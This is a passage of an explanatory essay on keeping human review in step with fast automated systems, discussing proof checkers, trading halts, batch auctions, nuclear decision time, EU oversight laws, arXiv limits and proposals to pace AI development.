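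But Lean doesn't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. Every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, so Lean would accept a very short proof of a trivial statement. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

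How long that takes varies. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of mathematics, the statement of the theorem. Physics can be harder to state. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists then checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement, they said they were satisfied. They had not needed to master the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

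The checker can itself be faulty. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let a false proof through in the summer of 2026. People can reduce this risk by running the same proof through several independent checkers, which takes computing time but little human attention.

Few business decisions come with a complete proof, but parts of them can be checked in the same way. The company with 50 agents could have a program reject every refund larger than the original payment. This check requires no judgement, and it would leave the reviewer more time to consider whether an angry customer deserves a refund.

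In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Such a check could prove that a program follows the written rules for every possible family. But if the people who wrote the rules forgot about grandparents raising a child, the program would pass the check and still refuse those grandparents every time until somebody thought to ask about them.

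## Can rules hold decisions to a slower pace?

If people can't keep up with a fast system, a rule could make the system wait. Financial exchanges have long experience with such rules because trading programs became faster than human traders years before companies had AI agents, and because an exchange can delay every program that uses it.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's algorithm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while other investors were selling far more than usual. At 2:45:28 p.m. a safety program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed,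 prices stabilised and then rose.

The official report on the crash, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), treats the five-second pause as a success, although nobody can work out what is happening to a market in that time. It says that pauses let people reassess their strategies and let algorithms reset, in a passage reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). In a pause this short, resetting the algorithms probably mattered more than giving people time to reassess. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping the original seller.

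Prices might have started to recover at that moment even without the pause. The pause also covered only the E-Mini, and trading in many individual shares kept breaking down afterward. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because programs matched orders with placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at.

Regulators soon extended the idea to shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that made all US exchanges stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. These rules, called circuit breakers, have changed in detail but are still in use. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause in late-afternoon trading if a contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US exchanges stopped all share trading on four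 days, each time for 15 minutes, which is long enough for a person to read the news and call a colleague.

On 4 January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in share prices, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders who saw prices nearing a limit had a reason to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the limit. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended the rule, which had lasted four days.

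Markets also close overnight, a much older pause that is getting shorter. According to the SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (2026), the systems that publish American share prices are due to run about 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 6 December 2026. Exchanges still need approval to trade during the added hours.

### Auctions that remove the race

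A halt interrupts trading only in an emergency. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a permanent change that would make a slight speed advantage almost worthless.

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news then raises their value to $10.10. The firm hurries to cancel its offer, while its rivals hurry to accept it and make $90. If the firm has nine equally fast rivals, it has a one in ten chance of cancelling before any of them accepts. Firms that expect such losses charge everyone else more to trade. They also spend heavily on faster equipment, but none gains an advantage when they all do so.

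Budish and colleagues would hold an auction at fixed intervals instead, for example every tenth of a second:

1. The exchange collects orders during the interval without showing them to other traders. Anyone can change or cancel an order until the interval ends.
2. It then ranks the offers to buy from the highest price down and the offers to sell from the lowest price up.
3. If some buyers will pay at least what some sellers want, the exchange finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and all those trades take place at that price.
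4. Unfilled orders wait for the next auction, unless their owners cancel them.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example from Taiwan. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 dollars and 50 at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. The auction sells 20 shares at 10.00 and leaves 30 on offer at that price. If nobody will pay more than 9.99, no shares are sold.

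In the earlier example, the firm whose offer is out of date now has until the end of the interval to cancel it. If it forgets, its rivals have to bid against one another in the same auction, which drives the price up towards $10.10 and leaves them little profit. Being faster helps only when the news comes so late in the interval that a fast firm can react before the end and a slow one cannot. If one firm is faster by *δ* and the interval lasts *τ*, this happens in a share

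$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

of cases. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster would benefit about once in 1,000 times.

Taiwan's stock exchange used such auctions throughout the day, holding them every five seconds from 2014. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange was the only major market to do so when it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, hoping to make trading more efficient. Indriawan and colleagues compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with Korean ones and found that both the number of shares traded and trading costs rose after the switch, with the extra cost occurring in frequently traded shares. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that continuous trading reduced trading costs. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the result. The switch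 also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which makes both studies harder to interpret.

Exchanges have a financial reason to prefer continuous trading. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) estimate that US exchanges earned $675–790 million in 2015 from selling speed, for example by renting out space for traders' computers next to their own. Trading fees averaged only a hundredth of a cent per share. An exchange that switched to auctions would attract traders and could charge them more. But if others copied it, competition would bring fees back down, and all of them would have lost the income from speed. The exchanges therefore do best if none of them switches. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the review game, except that here cooperation between rivals keeps the market fast. Budish and colleagues think a law requiring auctions would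 work, and that a temporary monopoly for the first exchange to switch might too.

The American exchange IEX chose a simpler remedy, called a speed bump. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Price changes take 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres, so IEX's software can often detect a change elsewhere and correct an outdated offer before a fast trader's order gets through the coil.

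The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX use the coil for shares in 2016. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to allow a similar exchange for options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a set price. The rule has lasted ten years, but traders who dislike it can trade elsewhere. InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026) reports that IEX handles about 3% of equities trading.

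IEX's delay is also about 700 times shorter than the quarter of a second a person needs to react, and even an auction every tenth of a second gives nobody time to think. Both measures reduce the reward for speed, which may matter more in a race than adding time for thought, but only the longer halts bring trading anywhere near human pace.

### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The system had registered sunlight reflected by clouds as missile launches. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself,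 and his superiors might have caught the error without him, so it is unclear how close the world came to war.

Such errors are most dangerous under launch on warning, the practice of firing before the enemy's missiles land and destroy one's own. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose officers need eight minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and crews need another eight to receive an order and launch. The president then has 14 minutes to decide. If a nearby submarine fires a missile that lands in 15 minutes, the president has no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

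In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement is not legally binding and provides no way to check compliance, and Russia was not a party to it. It could last anyway, because few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. But it does not give the person making the decision any more time. A president could approve a launch after six minutes, on the advice of officers relying on a faulty warning system, and still comply with it fully.

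A country gains more time by making it safe to wait. If its submarines would survive a first strike, its leaders can wait to see whether any warheads explode before they respond. Two countries could also agree to store their warheads away from their missiles, so that neither could launch within minutes. This would work well in calm periods, but in a crisis each would fear that the other had secretly begun to put its warheads back, and would want to finish first.

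### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, notes that regulators do not accept a token review as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

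Courts have to some extent enforced Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court rejected Uber's claim that people had properly reviewed decisions to dismiss some of its drivers, finding that the human review was little more than symbolic. That year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

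But the article doesn't set a minimum time for a review. An official who has to review 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, even if she is knowledgeable and free to disagree. A court may eventually decide that two minutes was not enough, but only if someone sues and can find out how long she spent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that one of the main causes was a delay in writing the technical standards.

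Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the article requires the company that builds a system to make oversight possible, but the law doesn't clearly require the organisation that uses the system to carry out that oversight. That organisation must assign competent people and monitor the system, but one person could still be left watching thousands of actions an hour. The article also assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop it safely. An emergency stop is of little use if nobody foresaw the situation that calls for it, and undoing an agent's work is possible only if there is a safe earlier state to return to.

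Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. They could still confirm the match in seconds.

US policy on autonomous weapons also gives people more time to deliberate before a weapon enters service than when someone uses it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which could give them months to ask what a weapon might do wrong. But supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of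 defence can waive it for urgent military need. The Pentagon also enforces the policy on itself, so a government that wanted faster weapons could change it.

Laws can guarantee people time if someone measures whether they get it. EU rules require lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and a device in the cab records whether they do. A similar rule could limit how many automated refusals one official may review in a day. The official might still not think carefully about each refusal, but her employer couldn't assign her more than she had time to consider.

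### Limits on scientific papers

Scientists use AI to write papers faster than other people can assess them. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and they rose again to 42,152 in October.

That is a 4.4% increase in one month, whereas doubling in two years requires average monthly growth of only 2.9%. The limit may still have had an effect, since October is usually a busy month and submissions might have risen even more without it. But the effect would likely be small, because most researchers probably never wanted to post three papers in a month, and five co-authors who take turns as submitter can still post ten. Moderators could therefore have more work than before even if arXiv enforced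 the limit perfectly. The limit also doesn't require anyone to spend longer on a paper.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is trying stricter rules for 2027. Its organisers worry that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. In November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

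So STOC's rules haven't reduced the number of papers below its earlier level either. The video may still help, because an author has to spend some time learning what the paper contains. An AI could write the script, but a reviewer who watches the author struggle through it learns that the author may not understand the paper. The organisers could sharply reduce the number of papers by allowing only one per author, but they would then turn away good work by productive researchers.

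Some theoretical computer scientists instead want to change the reward for writing many papers. They have urged universities to consider at most three of a job applicant's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the applicant understands them. A fourth paper would then not improve the applicant's chances, much as being a microsecond faster barely helps a trader in an auction. But researchers would still want to write more papers if their funders kept counting them.

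### Proposals to pace AI development

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

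The company waits until the safeguards work, rather than for a fixed period. That might take a month, or the company might wait indefinitely if nobody can make them work. The delay therefore has a purpose, which many delays lack. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and companies eager to continue are poorly placed to do it.

The rule also needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

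$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would require companies to show their safeguards before going below a set level.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next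 word of a newspaper article. Companies could then obey the limit while the abilities people worry about kept growing.

Besides Kaplan's objections to the measure, an agreement would have to deal with companies that don't join. Suppose three companies agree to wait and a fourth, six months behind them, does not. If the three need four months to show that their safeguards work, they will still be ahead when they resume, but if they need a year, the fourth will pass the limit first, possibly with no safeguards. Unless the three can persuade or force it to join, they have about six months to work on safety before the agreement comes under severe strain.

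The computing power used in training is harder to disguise than perplexity, because it takes large data centres and a lot of electricity. The EU already uses it in rules that, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, require a company to notify the European Commission's AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross a threshold for systemic risk, for example because of the computing power involved. The company then has extra duties to assess and report risks, but it doesn't have to stop and wait. A fixed threshold would also become less effective over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a company could reach that ability with an eighth of the original amount. The limit would have to fall just as quickly to have the same effect.

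### What the lasting rules share

| Rule | Who enforces it | What someone gains by breaking it alone | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trading halts | Exchanges and the SEC | Almost nothing | Yes |
| China's trading halt of 2016 | Exchanges and the regulator | Almost nothing | No, suspended after four days |
| Taiwan's auctions | One exchange | Nothing for a trader | Until the exchange ended them |
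| IEX's speed bump | One exchange | Nothing for a trader on IEX | Yes, with a small market share |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | Nobody | Probably little | No known breach |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Regulators and courts | Lower staff costs | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Regulators | Lower staff costs | Postponed |
| US autonomous weapons policy | The Pentagon | Faster weapons | Hard to tell from outside |
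| arXiv's monthly limit | arXiv | More papers | Too early to tell, but the total still rose |
| Limits on AI ability | Nobody yet | A lead over rivals | Only a proposal |

The American trading halts work because a trader who ignores one has nowhere to trade. In the review game, A could skip review and take business from B, but no firm can do that while the exchange is stopped. Handgun waiting periods are similar, since the seller keeps the gun until the wait is over. Trading halts are also triggered by a number that a computer can check, so nobody has to argue while prices are falling about whether a 10% move is "meaningful" or "appropriate".

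China's rule also had these advantages, but it failed because traders could gain by acting just before it took effect. A limit on AI could cause a similar rush if companies knew when it would begin and could finish training a stronger model first. Taiwan's auctions show a different weakness. A single exchange that can easily enforce a rule can also easily end it if it wants more trading.

A company can apply the successful rules internally. The hospital with the purchasing agent could send all its orders through one program that waits 24 hours before placing any order the hospital couldn't later cancel. The agent would gain nothing by working faster, the program could measure the delay exactly, and no order could reach a supplier by another route. The manager might still approve the order without reading it, but she would have a day to read it. Rival armies and AI companies don't share such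 a program, so each has to trust the others to wait or find a way to check that they do.
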